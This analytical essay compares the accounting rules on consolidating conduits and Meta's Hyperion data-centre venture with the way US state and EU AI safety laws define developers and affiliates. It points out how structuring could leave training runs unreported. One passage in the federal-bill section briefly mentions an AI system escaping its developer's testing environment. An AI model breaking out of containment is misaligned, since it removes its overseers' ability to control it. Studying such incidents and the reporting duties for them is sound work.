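The notes could be so small because the banks' models assigned large losses an extremely low probability. In an invented example, a conduit has $10 billion of assets and the bank sells a $10 million note for it. For simplicity, the table measures losses from the assets' full value instead of from the average outcome, which makes little difference here.

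| Outcome | Chance | Total loss | Buyer of the note loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults | almost 90% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A few defaults | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Severe crisis | 0.01% | $1,000 million | $10 million | $990 million |

The buyer's probability-weighted losses are about $1 million and the bank's are about $0.1 million. The buyer bears 91% of the total, so it consolidates the conduit. The bank reports none of the $10 billion, although it would lose $990 million in a crisis and the buyer can lose at most $10 million.

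The result depends on the chance of a severe crisis, which is very uncertain. If that chance is 1% instead of 0.01%, the bank's weighted losses rise to $9.9 million, compared with the buyer's $1.1 million, and the bank has to consolidate. The note in this example is 0.1% of the conduit's assets. Acharya and colleagues, citing an industry group's estimate, give the same percentage for expected-loss notes relative to all conduit assets.

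A developer could avoid a majority test in a safety log just as easily. If a rule assigned each AI training run to whoever supplied most of the chips, a developer could rent just over half the chips from a partner, direct the whole run, and leave the run out of its own log.

### Evidence that the banks were avoiding the rules

Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, studied how sponsors reacted to FIN 46 and a similar Canadian rule. They found that the volume of conduits' commercial paper began to decline when FASB first proposed the change, mainly because North American banks cut back, and that these banks undertook costly restructurings to avoid consolidating. Acharya and colleagues, citing their work, count 13 banks that reported restructuring conduits for this reason, including almost all the American banks with large conduit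 businesses. Citibank restructured two large conduits and had less than $1 billion of conduit assets left on its balance sheet. In 2004 Bank of America was running $45.4 billion of unconsolidated conduits and $7.7 billion of consolidated ones.

American bank regulators made avoidance more rewarding. In July 2004 they let banks exclude consolidated conduits from risk-based capital requirements. A bank that had promised to pay off a conduit's paper under a "liquidity guarantee" needed only a tenth of the capital required for the same assets on its balance sheet, or about $0.8 million instead of $8 million for every $100 million. Banks also had to pass a simpler test comparing capital with total assets, which excluded conduits only if the accounting rules did. Banks therefore still had a reason to use expected-loss notes after the exemption.

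Regulators treated liquidity guarantees leniently on the theory that they covered a temporary shortage of cash, not bad assets. The bank did not have to pay if the conduit's assets were in default. But the contracts defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a downgrade to junk status, while half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors could nearly always get their money back before the assets officially defaulted, which would leave the bank with the losses.

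Acharya and colleagues tested whether avoiding capital requirements was the motive. They used Moody's reports on 938 conduits and the accounts of 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. For each bank and year, they compared its equity as a share of its assets with the amount of paper it had backed with liquidity guarantees, controlling for the bank's size, profitability and funding, general trends, and lasting differences between banks. A bank whose equity ratio was 2.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 10 percentage points less guaranteed paper relative to its equity, a large difference given that the average was about 25%.

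They then repeated the analysis for "credit guarantees", which protected investors in almost the same way but saved no capital, and the relationship disappeared. This is good evidence that banks used conduits to save capital, because banks that simply wanted more funding or more investments should have used both kinds of guarantee. However, the study is observational, and the link was weak and statistically insignificant when they used the regulators' own measure of capital. They expected this, since conduits helped weak banks keep that measure looking healthy. Evidence from Spain and Portugal supports the same conclusion, since both countries required full capital for conduits and their banks did not sponsor any.

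The study is less informative about the effect of FIN 46 alone. Conduits' commercial paper stopped growing in late 2001, when FASB began its review, and began growing rapidly again in late 2004. By then the banks had restructured their conduits and the regulators had granted the exemption, so either could explain the recovery.

### August 2007

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Investors in conduits began to worry about similar assets. Within a day, the interest rate on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate, and many investors refused to buy new paper. The amount of paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

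The banks now had to honour their guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had entered default by the end of 2008, and that every investor with a liquidity guarantee got paid in full. They estimated that the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that conduit assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Citigroup had sponsored $92.7 billion of conduit paper at the start of 2007, slightly more than its core regulatory capital of $90.9 billion. Stock-market investors seem to have understood that the banks would bear the losses. Banks whose conduits were as large as their equity lost about 1.1% more of their share value over three days than banks with no conduits.

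The sponsors' models had assigned almost no weight to such an event. *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits*, an accounting paper of October 2007, warned them that they could not dismiss it as an anomaly. Whenever FIN 46(R) required a sponsor to reconsider consolidation, for example because a conduit had bought new assets, the sponsor had to use the market's current estimate of default risk, even if it thought that estimate was wrong. It might then have to consolidate because the buyers of its notes no longer bore most of the expected losses. The test was therefore likely to put conduits on sponsors' balance sheets too late to give investors the warning they needed.

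One later critique, *FASB Failure to Regulate*, blames FASB's rules for letting banks avoid capital requirements. Regulators share the blame, since they chose in 2004 to exclude conduits from capital calculations even though the accounting rules had brought them onto banks' balance sheets. European experience also suggests that better consolidation rules would not have been enough, because readers could have seen the risk in complete accounts without anyone being obliged to act on it. Banks there had to consolidate their conduits once they adopted international accounting standards, but most of their regulators continued to calculate capital as if the conduits were off the balance sheet. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had sponsored conduit paper worth more than twice its core capital.

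### FAS 167: power and significant exposure

In September 2008 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Transparency in Accounting* (2008), on how off-balance-sheet entities had contributed to the crisis and what FASB proposed to do about them. FASB issued its answer, Statement No. 167 or FAS 167, on June 12, 2009, and most companies had to apply it from January 2010. It kept the idea of a VIE but changed the test for the primary beneficiary. A company must now consolidate a VIE if it has both of the following:

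- power over the activities that do most to determine how well the entity performs economically; and
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the entity.

In the example, the sponsor chooses the assets and arranges the borrowing, the decisions that matter most to the entity's performance. It also stands to lose 16 on assets of 100, so it has both characteristics and must consolidate. The buyer of the note has a larger share of expected losses, 52.5% against the sponsor's 40%, but does not consolidate because it has no power over those decisions. Selling a bigger note might not let the sponsor avoid consolidation. If the note absorbed 30, the sponsor could still lose 7, and its fees might be significant on their own.

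Under FAS 167, companies no longer have to calculate expected losses to find the primary beneficiary, and they may not rely on that calculation alone. Lawyers at Mayer Brown noted in Mondaq (2009) that this change removed the basis on which many conduit sponsors had avoided consolidation. The standard did not exempt existing structures.

FASB illustrated the test with a conduit that resembles real ones. The conduit has $98 of short-term debt and $2 of notes that absorb the first losses. Its sponsor covers further credit losses up to 5% of the assets, promises cash if the short-term debt does not sell, approves every purchase and sets the terms of the debt. FASB concludes that the sponsor must consolidate the conduit. In another illustration, the sponsor of an investment vehicle has made no such promise but would feel obliged to rescue the vehicle to protect its reputation. FASB counts that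 unwritten obligation as exposure to losses.

Several provisions target arrangements that exist mainly on paper. Companies must ignore any term that has no real effect on power or exposure, and must consider arrangements outside the written contracts. Power counts even if its holder never uses it. Financial exposure much greater than a sponsor's official power is a reason to suspect that the sponsor has more power than the documents show. A right to remove the party in charge matters only if one investor can use it alone, and a right that applies only after bankruptcy or a breach of contract does not reduce that party's power. Chewco's right to remove Enron from JEDI applied only in such cases.

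### Objections to the new test, and the 2015 amendment

Under FAS 167, companies no longer have to simulate thousands of defaults, but they must make difficult judgements about which activities matter most and what "significant" means. Two companies may reach different answers, and Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that, in theory, more than one could consolidate the same entity. A fixed threshold would produce more consistent answers, but the expected-loss notes showed how easily a bank can arrange to stay just below it.

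Banks had a different complaint, that consolidation puts all of a VIE's debts on the sponsor's balance sheet even if the lenders have no claim on the sponsor. When regulators proposed to align capital requirements with the new accounts, Ronen and Sagat (2009), in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, argued that some of the newly consolidated items did not add to a bank's risk. They pointed out that FAS 167 provided for showing such items separately, and wanted the capital rules to reflect this. Separate presentation is reasonable for an entity that truly gets no support from its sponsor, but the experience of 2007 suggests that sponsors did bear risk from conduits with liquidity guarantees.

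The test can also leave an entity with no primary beneficiary, as the old one could. FASB gives the example of two unrelated drinks companies that set up a joint venture with $95 million of debt and $5 million of equity. Each has half the votes. One makes the drink and the other distributes and sells it, but every important decision needs the consent of both. They share power, so neither consolidates the venture, although each could lose or gain a significant amount. If the example is changed only to remove the consent requirement, whichever company directs the more important activities has to consolidate the venture and include the $95 million of debt on its balance sheet.

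FASB's defence is that neither company controls such a venture. Enron had made the same argument about JEDI, with good reason while CalPERS was its partner. The rules give some protection against sham partners, because the parties must be unrelated and the consent must have a real effect. A company must also disclose its involvement in VIEs that it does not consolidate, including the most it could lose. Investors can learn about the joint venture from the notes to the accounts, even though its debt is on neither company's balance sheet.

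FAS 167 could also have made fund managers report their clients' money as their own assets, because managers direct the investments and earn fees that may be significant. According to JD Supra, FASB proposed in November 2009 to delay the new rules for some funds while it worked on a common approach with its international counterpart. A 2015 amendment replaced the delay with permanent changes and made market-rate fees less likely to trigger consolidation. FASB (2015) also sets out a separate test for limited partnerships, which are now VIEs unless the limited partners can remove the general partner or take part in the partnership's significant decisions.

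Deloitte's *Appendix C — Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns* explains that the 2015 amendment further reduced the role of expected-loss calculations. The amendment still required both power and potentially significant exposure. Meta used this version of the test when it left its Hyperion data centre off its balance sheet.

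## Meta's Hyperion data centre: the current test applied to AI computing

Hyperion is a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, it is the site of Meta's largest cluster of computers for training AI. Meta started building the campus alone. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture, in which it kept 20% and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80%.

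### The venture and its lenders

The partners expect to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. When it announced the deal, Meta (2025) said that each side would pay its share of this cost. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

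Beignet Investor, the holding company for Blue Owl's stake, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Its position is much like Chewco's in JEDI, since both borrowed money to own a share of another entity. Blue Owl's 80% of the development cost is only $21.6 billion, so the bonds presumably also cover other costs, such as interest due before Meta starts paying rent in 2029.

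Meta manages the construction, will manage the finished property, and will rent the whole campus. Each lease initially lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for a total of up to 20 years. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), so they mature around when the longest possible lease would end. But Meta has committed to only $12.31 billion of rent, less than half of what the bondholders lent.

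The lenders therefore wanted protection in case Meta left early, and Meta guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), this guarantee fuelled a bidding war among lenders.

If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it must pay any amount by which the property's market value falls short of the guaranteed value. The guaranteed values total about $28 billion at first and decrease over time. If Meta left in 2033, when the guaranteed total had dropped to $25 billion, and the campus was then worth $15 billion, Meta would pay the venture $10 billion.

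### Who bears the losses

Meta agrees that the venture is a VIE, so whether it must consolidate the venture depends on its exposure and power, regardless of the size of its stake.

Meta's exposure is plainly significant. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter gives its maximum possible loss as $45.99 billion, made up of four parts. Meta does not state its future funding commitments separately, so the table's figure for them is what remains after subtracting the other items from the total.

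| Part of Meta's maximum loss, March 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stake in the venture, as recorded on Meta's balance sheet | $2.37 billion |
| Rent for the initial lease terms | $12.31 billion |
| Guarantee of the campus's value | about $28 billion |
| Future funding commitments | about $3.3 billion |
| Total | $45.99 billion |

Only the $2.37 billion stake is on the balance sheet. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not think a payment is probable. The consolidation test covers losses that *could* be significant, even if they are improbable, so Meta relies on the other half of the test and says that it lacks the necessary power.

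### Who makes the decisions that matter most

Meta concluded that the most important decisions concern "remarketing" the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It says that it lacks power over these decisions and is therefore not the primary beneficiary.

There is a reasonable case for this view. Meta has promised rent only until about 2033, and the buildings should last much longer. If Meta leaves, the venture's income will depend on whether it finds another tenant and what that tenant pays. One of FASB's examples also suggests why remarketing is so important. In it, a company leases property from a VIE for five years, guarantees part of the property's value, maintains it, and handles its resale if the company chooses not to buy it. FASB concludes that the company must consolidate the VIE. Meta's position at Hyperion is similar, except that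 Meta says it does not control the resale.

The best-known critic is Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal, who questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, before most other journalists. McKenna (2026) summarizes his argument in *Beyond the hype*. Contractors are building the campus to Meta's specialized needs, so Weil finds it implausible to treat Hyperion as a general-purpose property that another tenant could easily take over. Meta also directs the construction and will maintain the buildings, and both affect the campus's value.

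Meta's choices also determine whether anyone will need to remarket the campus. If it renews every lease for the full 20 years, the venture will have no empty buildings to let until 2049. Meta could reply that being able to decide whether to stay does not turn a tenant into a landlord, but few tenants guarantee $28 billion of their landlord's property. Meta holds a 20% stake yet would cover most of a fall in the campus's value, and such a mismatch between exposure and formal power is grounds for suspicion under FASB's standard. The critics have a good case on these facts, but the answer depends on who can approve new tenants and sales under the venture's agreements, and Meta's filing gives its conclusion without quoting those terms.

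FASB's 2003 rule might well have produced a different result, because Meta's guarantee could easily have left Meta with most of the expected losses. FASB later added the power requirement to stop banks avoiding consolidation, but that requirement allows Meta to keep a large part of the risk at Hyperion without consolidating.

### What EY's note means

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the 2025 accounts, including the treatment of Hyperion, and gave them an unqualified opinion. It also marked the decision not to consolidate as a critical audit matter. Such a matter involves a material part of the accounts, was or had to be discussed with the company's audit committee, and requires especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor. EY wrote that auditing Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required" in identifying the activities that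 mattered most and deciding whether Meta directed them.

The label does not mean EY thought the accounting was wrong or aggressive. Meta's managers had to make the judgement, and EY had to check whether the contracts and other evidence supported it. The Wall Street Journal nevertheless called the note a "red flag". IFR similarly described the issue as a close call that another auditor might have decided differently.

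McKenna disagrees that the label is a warning, because auditors use it for many complicated but ordinary matters, such as uncertain tax positions. She still finds this note more informative than most because it was new and concerned one unusual transaction. In data she downloaded in mid-February 2026, only a handful of large American companies had received more critical audit matters than the year before. According to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, which relays the Journal's report, such a label is rare for a single prominent deal at a major client.

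Congress responded to Enron's collapse by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which now requires auditors to disclose critical audit matters. Enron's investors received no comparable note about Chewco in 1997, although Andersen had reviewed the deal. In its note, EY showed Meta's investors which judgement to question but gave them little new evidence to assess it themselves.

### How large the hidden obligations are

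Adding Hyperion's debt to its balance sheet would not threaten Meta, which had $58.7 billion of long-term debt and $243.7 billion of equity in March 2026. Adding all $27.3 billion of the bonds would increase its long-term debt by 46%, but its ratio of long-term debt to equity would rise only from about 0.24 to 0.35. Consolidating the venture might not bring in all the bonds, because they are Beignet Investor's debt and accountants would also have to decide whether to consolidate that company. Enron had far more to gain from keeping debt off its balance sheet because it had to protect its credit rating.

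IFR saw no such pressure on Meta and questioned whether the structure was worth the trouble. The bonds' price rose about 10 points when trading began, which suggests the borrower had offered investors more than it needed to.

Industry totals are much larger. Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, estimated in July 2026 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations, about eight times the amount four years earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, compares this with the companies' $1.35 trillion of reported debt and describes the hidden amount as money tied up in vehicles like Enron's.

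That description is hard to reconcile with the $1.65 trillion total, which would take about 60 bond issues as large as Hyperion's to reach. Future rent and purchase commitments almost certainly make up much of it. In March 2026 Meta alone had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun and had another $237.7 billion of non-cancellable commitments, mostly for cloud computing, servers, data centres and other hardware. Together these are about nine times its maximum loss at Hyperion. *“消失”的万亿债务* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives a larger estimate of $2.13 trillion for the same five companies, which includes $831 billion of signed leases not yet on balance sheets, as well as purchase and construction commitments.

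Such promises are real obligations, and a company might struggle to meet them if demand for AI fell. But they differ from a loan that a company has already received and spent through a separate entity. A company that signs a lease will get the use of a building in return, and the lease will appear on its balance sheet when it begins.

### Disclosure and the rules up to December 2026

Meta's arrangement is disclosed and lawful, which is the main difference from Enron's. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Stanciuc quotes, said that Enron's crime was hiding its special-purpose vehicles, not having them. Meta announced the venture, named its partner, and published the size of its guarantee and the most it could lose. That partner, Blue Owl, is an outsider, whereas Michael Kopper worked for Enron. Investors who disagree with Meta's accounting can add the obligations back to its balance sheet themselves.

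They may not have everything they need to do so. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, complained in February 2026 that "limitations" in large cloud companies' disclosures might hide the full extent of their liabilities. Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* reports that lawmakers had also begun to examine the arrangement. Johannesson, in *A Look At Litigation Risks From Financing The AI Buildout*, warns that gaps between a company's accounts and its real exposure to a project could become an issue in investor lawsuits.

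By early December 2026 regulators had studied such deals without changing the consolidation test. In December 2025 an official in the SEC's accounting office said that data-centre arrangements could raise VIE questions and that companies needed to assess power and exposure over an entity's whole life. In April 2026 FASB began a research project on data centres and their financing. CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026) notes that the board gave no timetable for deciding whether to consider new rules. FASB's investor committee discussed the subject in May, according to Deloitte's *FASB Posts Highlights of IAC’s May 28 Meeting* (2026).

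In October FASB proposed changes to the equity method (Bramwell, 2026, *FASB Focuses on Equity Method Investments in Latest Proposal*). Meta uses this method for Hyperion, recording its 20% stake as a single investment instead of listing the venture's assets and debts. The proposal could therefore affect how Meta reports the stake, but it would not determine whether Meta has to consolidate the venture.

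In August the SEC exempted a major group of data-centre securitizations from disclosure and investor-protection requirements that apply to similar deals, according to *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Bramwell, 2026).

IFR had doubted that other companies could safely copy Hyperion, because their auditors might not accept the same judgement. Meta continued to form joint ventures despite the attention. In March 2026 it decided to contribute $1.48 billion of data-centre assets to a project with another company. Insider Monkey's *Meta (META), BlackRock (BLK) Form $14 Billion AI Data Center Venture* reports that Meta formed a joint venture with BlackRock, a large asset manager, in July.

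### Who runs the computers

Whoever is right about the accounting, Meta will have operational control of the computing at Hyperion. It has leased all the facilities, so unless it sublets them, its staff will choose which models to train there, when to stop a training run and which safety tests to run. These decisions need not affect the venture's results, because Meta owes rent even if it leaves the computers idle. Conversely, the choice of a tenant for 2033 may determine whether the venture makes money, but it does not affect how safely Meta trains a model in 2030.

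Meta can therefore apply the accounting test correctly and leave the campus out of its accounts, even while it directs every training run there. If a safety rule required developers to log all training in the data centres they consolidate, Meta could omit a run at Hyperion and still comply. A rule that required a log for each model, covering its training wherever it took place, would be less likely to leave this gap.

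Chip ownership would be a better guide at Hyperion, but not everywhere. Meta did not mention servers when it described the $27 billion budget, so it will probably buy or lease them separately. The table is based on the assumption that Meta buys them.

| Where Meta trains a model | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Who directs the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data centre | Meta | Meta | Meta |
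| Hyperion | The joint venture | Probably Meta | Meta |
| Rented cloud capacity | Cloud company or its landlord | Usually the cloud company | Meta |

A rule based on owning the building would cover only the first arrangement. A rule based on owning the chips would also cover Hyperion, but not the cloud capacity on which Meta has committed to spend large sums.

If financial exposure determined what belongs in the log, the log could also include work that Meta does not control. If Meta moved out in 2033 but kept its 20% stake, it could still lose money on the campus while another developer trained models there. Meta would have no training records of its own to enter, and the new tenant might have no financial interest in the venture beyond its lease.

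## How AI laws define the developer and its affiliates

American laws on advanced AI apply to whoever trains a model, regardless of who owns the building or the chips. If Meta trains a large enough model at Hyperion, it has the same duties as it would in its own data centre. But if a group of companies divides up the training, the laws' definitions of "developer" and "affiliate" determine which company, if any, has to report.

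California was the first state to enact a law on frontier AI. Its governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead applies according to who puts a model on the market.

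### California's definitions

The scope of SB 53 depends on four terms. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, and in plain terms the definitions are these:

- An affiliate is a person or company that controls another, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner, whether directly or through intermediaries.
- A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
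- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass that threshold.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A developer with 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. The law applies well before then, because it covers anyone who has started a run and intends to pass the threshold.

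The revenue test counts a parent's revenue towards the $500 million threshold, so a company cannot avoid the test by moving its research into a new subsidiary that sells nothing. If the parent has $600 million of revenue, the subsidiary becomes a large frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model.

SB 53 uses the word "affiliate" only once after defining it, in its revenue test. The law consolidates the revenue of a developer and its affiliates but leaves each company's duties separate.

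### Whose models the duties cover

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

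These duties concern the developer's own frontier models. If a parent and its subsidiary each train one, both are developers and each needs a framework. Gaps can arise when affiliates do important work without training a frontier model themselves. A subsidiary might produce training data, run safety tests, or train smaller models for use in a later, larger one. SB 53 gives such a subsidiary no duties of its own, and the parent has to describe the subsidiary's work only as far as it is relevant to the parent's models.

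A developer might also give an unreleased model to a research subsidiary, which runs thousands of copies of it. If the subsidiary is a "third party", the developer has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report. Otherwise, the subsidiary's work is presumably internal use, which belongs in the summaries the developer sends to the state. SB 53 does not define "third party" or "internal use".

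The law also does not treat giving a model to a third party as deployment if the main purpose is development or evaluation. A developer could argue that its affiliate is a third party that received the model for development, so neither the transparency report nor the summary is due. This argument would be strained for a wholly owned subsidiary but better for a joint venture in which the developer holds half the votes.

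SB 53 also leaves "control" undefined and sets no ownership percentage like those in some export controls. Unlike FASB's rules, it does not count employees' interests as the company's own. A training company owned by one of the developer's employees, as Chewco was owned by an Enron employee, would therefore be an affiliate only if a court decided that the developer controlled it.

### New York and Illinois

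New York's original RAISE Act classed companies as large developers if they had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the law's scope. A company that had spent billions of investors' money on training but had few sales would have been a large developer under the old test but is not one under the new one.

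The New York State Assembly's bill to amend the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches the definitions in California's SB 53 almost word for word. But it also defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", an entry missing from SB 53's list of definitions. New York could therefore treat several companies as a single developer if they planned a training run together.

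New York also requires each large frontier developer to file an ownership statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes ownership. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%, and most have no such owner. The developer does not have to list its subsidiaries, joint ventures, cloud suppliers or contractors, although their work could be missing from its records.

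The governor's terms for signing the original act also distinguished between affiliates and outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a provision that would let a developer describe the limits of its own knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an "unaffiliated third party" has modified. This suggests that the governor expected a developer to know more about what its affiliates do than about what outsiders do. The Assembly's bill does not include the provision, but it lets the state office that administers the act require additional reports, so the office could ask for information about affiliates without a new law.

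Illinois was the first state to require an annual audit by an independent outsider (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes New York's broad definition of a person and a similar ownership statement. Auditors check whether the developer has met its duties under the act, and the developer must give them all the materials they reasonably need. An auditor could ask for an affiliate's records if they concerned the developer's frontier models, but would have less reason to look at the affiliate's other work.

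MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three similar laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. Shared definitions simplify compliance, but because of them a gap in California's wording is likely to recur in the other two states.

### Providers and modifiers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company can therefore be the provider of a model even if it trained no part of it.

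The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The total is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

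Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, further training by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. An outside company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

The European approach handles outsourcing well, because a company that markets a model is still its provider even if it pays somebody else to train it. The approach is weaker for models that never reach the market. A model can fall outside the provider's duties if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. California's law applies from the start of training, whether or not the developer releases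 the model.

### Federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 they and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and has two higher tiers that depend on a company's spending on AI development as well as its revenue.

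| Tier | Gross revenue over three years, with affiliates | Spending on AI development over three years, with affiliates | Main extra duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework and annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

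A developer must meet both conditions to be "large", so one that had spent $5 billion on training but earned almost nothing would not qualify. The official who administers the act could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

The FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of incident than California's SB 53. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Rep. Erin Houchin alluded to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its escape incident, but the federal bill might have.

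The bill would also stop states from setting their own requirements for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause is meant to block. If Congress passed the bill, its definitions would matter much more than the states' definitions.

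In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators working on a separate proposal wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

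### One model trained by two companies

Suppose a parent company owns two subsidiaries, A and B. A trains a model with 7×10^25 operations on computers rented from a cloud company. It passes the model to B, which trains it with another 5×10^25 operations on the same computers, for a total of 1.2×10^26. The group has $2 billion in annual revenue, but B has none.

| Law | Most likely developer or provider, which must report | Main uncertainty |
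|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | B | Whether A's computing counts towards B's total |
| New York, RAISE Act | B, or A and B as a group | Which member of a group has to file |
| Illinois, SB 315 | B, or A and B as a group | Which member of a group has to file |
| EU, AI Act | Whichever company markets the model | Whether passing the model from A to B counts as marketing it |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | B | Whether A and B are affiliates |

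Under California's law, A's run is too small to produce a frontier model. B's training takes the total, which includes A's run, past 10^26 operations, so the finished model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and B used only 5×10^25 operations. If A's run does not count towards B's total, the frontier model would have no frontier developer, much as FASB's example of a joint venture with shared power has no primary beneficiary.

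A reasonable argument supports this strict reading. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. If the original run counts towards the start-up's total, the start-up becomes a frontier developer and has to report safety incidents, even though the legislature wanted to spare small companies. The EU's one-third rule would distinguish B from the start-up, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

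A court would probably still decide that B is the developer. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and the strict reading would let any group avoid the law by dividing each model between two subsidiaries. B would then be a large frontier developer, because the parent's and A's revenue would count, and it would need a framework for the finished model. A would still have no reporting duty. Even if A had lost control of the model during its own run and somebody had been injured, California would only have encouraged a report, because the model was still below the threshold.

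The parent might also be a developer if it ordered both runs, since SB 53 covers a person who "initiated" the training, a term it does not define. Making the parent responsible would resemble FASB's power test, and the parent is the company best able to obtain records from both subsidiaries. The cloud company is unlikely to be a developer under any of these laws if it only rents out computers.

New York and Illinois reach the right result more simply. If A and B planned the model together, they are a group acting in concert, and the group used all 1.2×10^26 operations. But neither state's text specifies which member must publish the framework or report an incident. If B filed New York's ownership statement, the statement would name the parent but would not have to mention A.

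In the EU, A's model passes the systemic-risk threshold before B starts work on it. If the parent sells the finished model under its own name, the parent is the provider, because it had A and B develop the model. If A first markets its version and B then modifies it independently, B also becomes a provider, because 5×10^25 is well over a third of 7×10^25. The Act does not define "affiliate", and it is unclear whether handing a model to a sister company counts as placing it on the market. If it does not count, and the group keeps the finished model for exempt internal work, there may be no provider.

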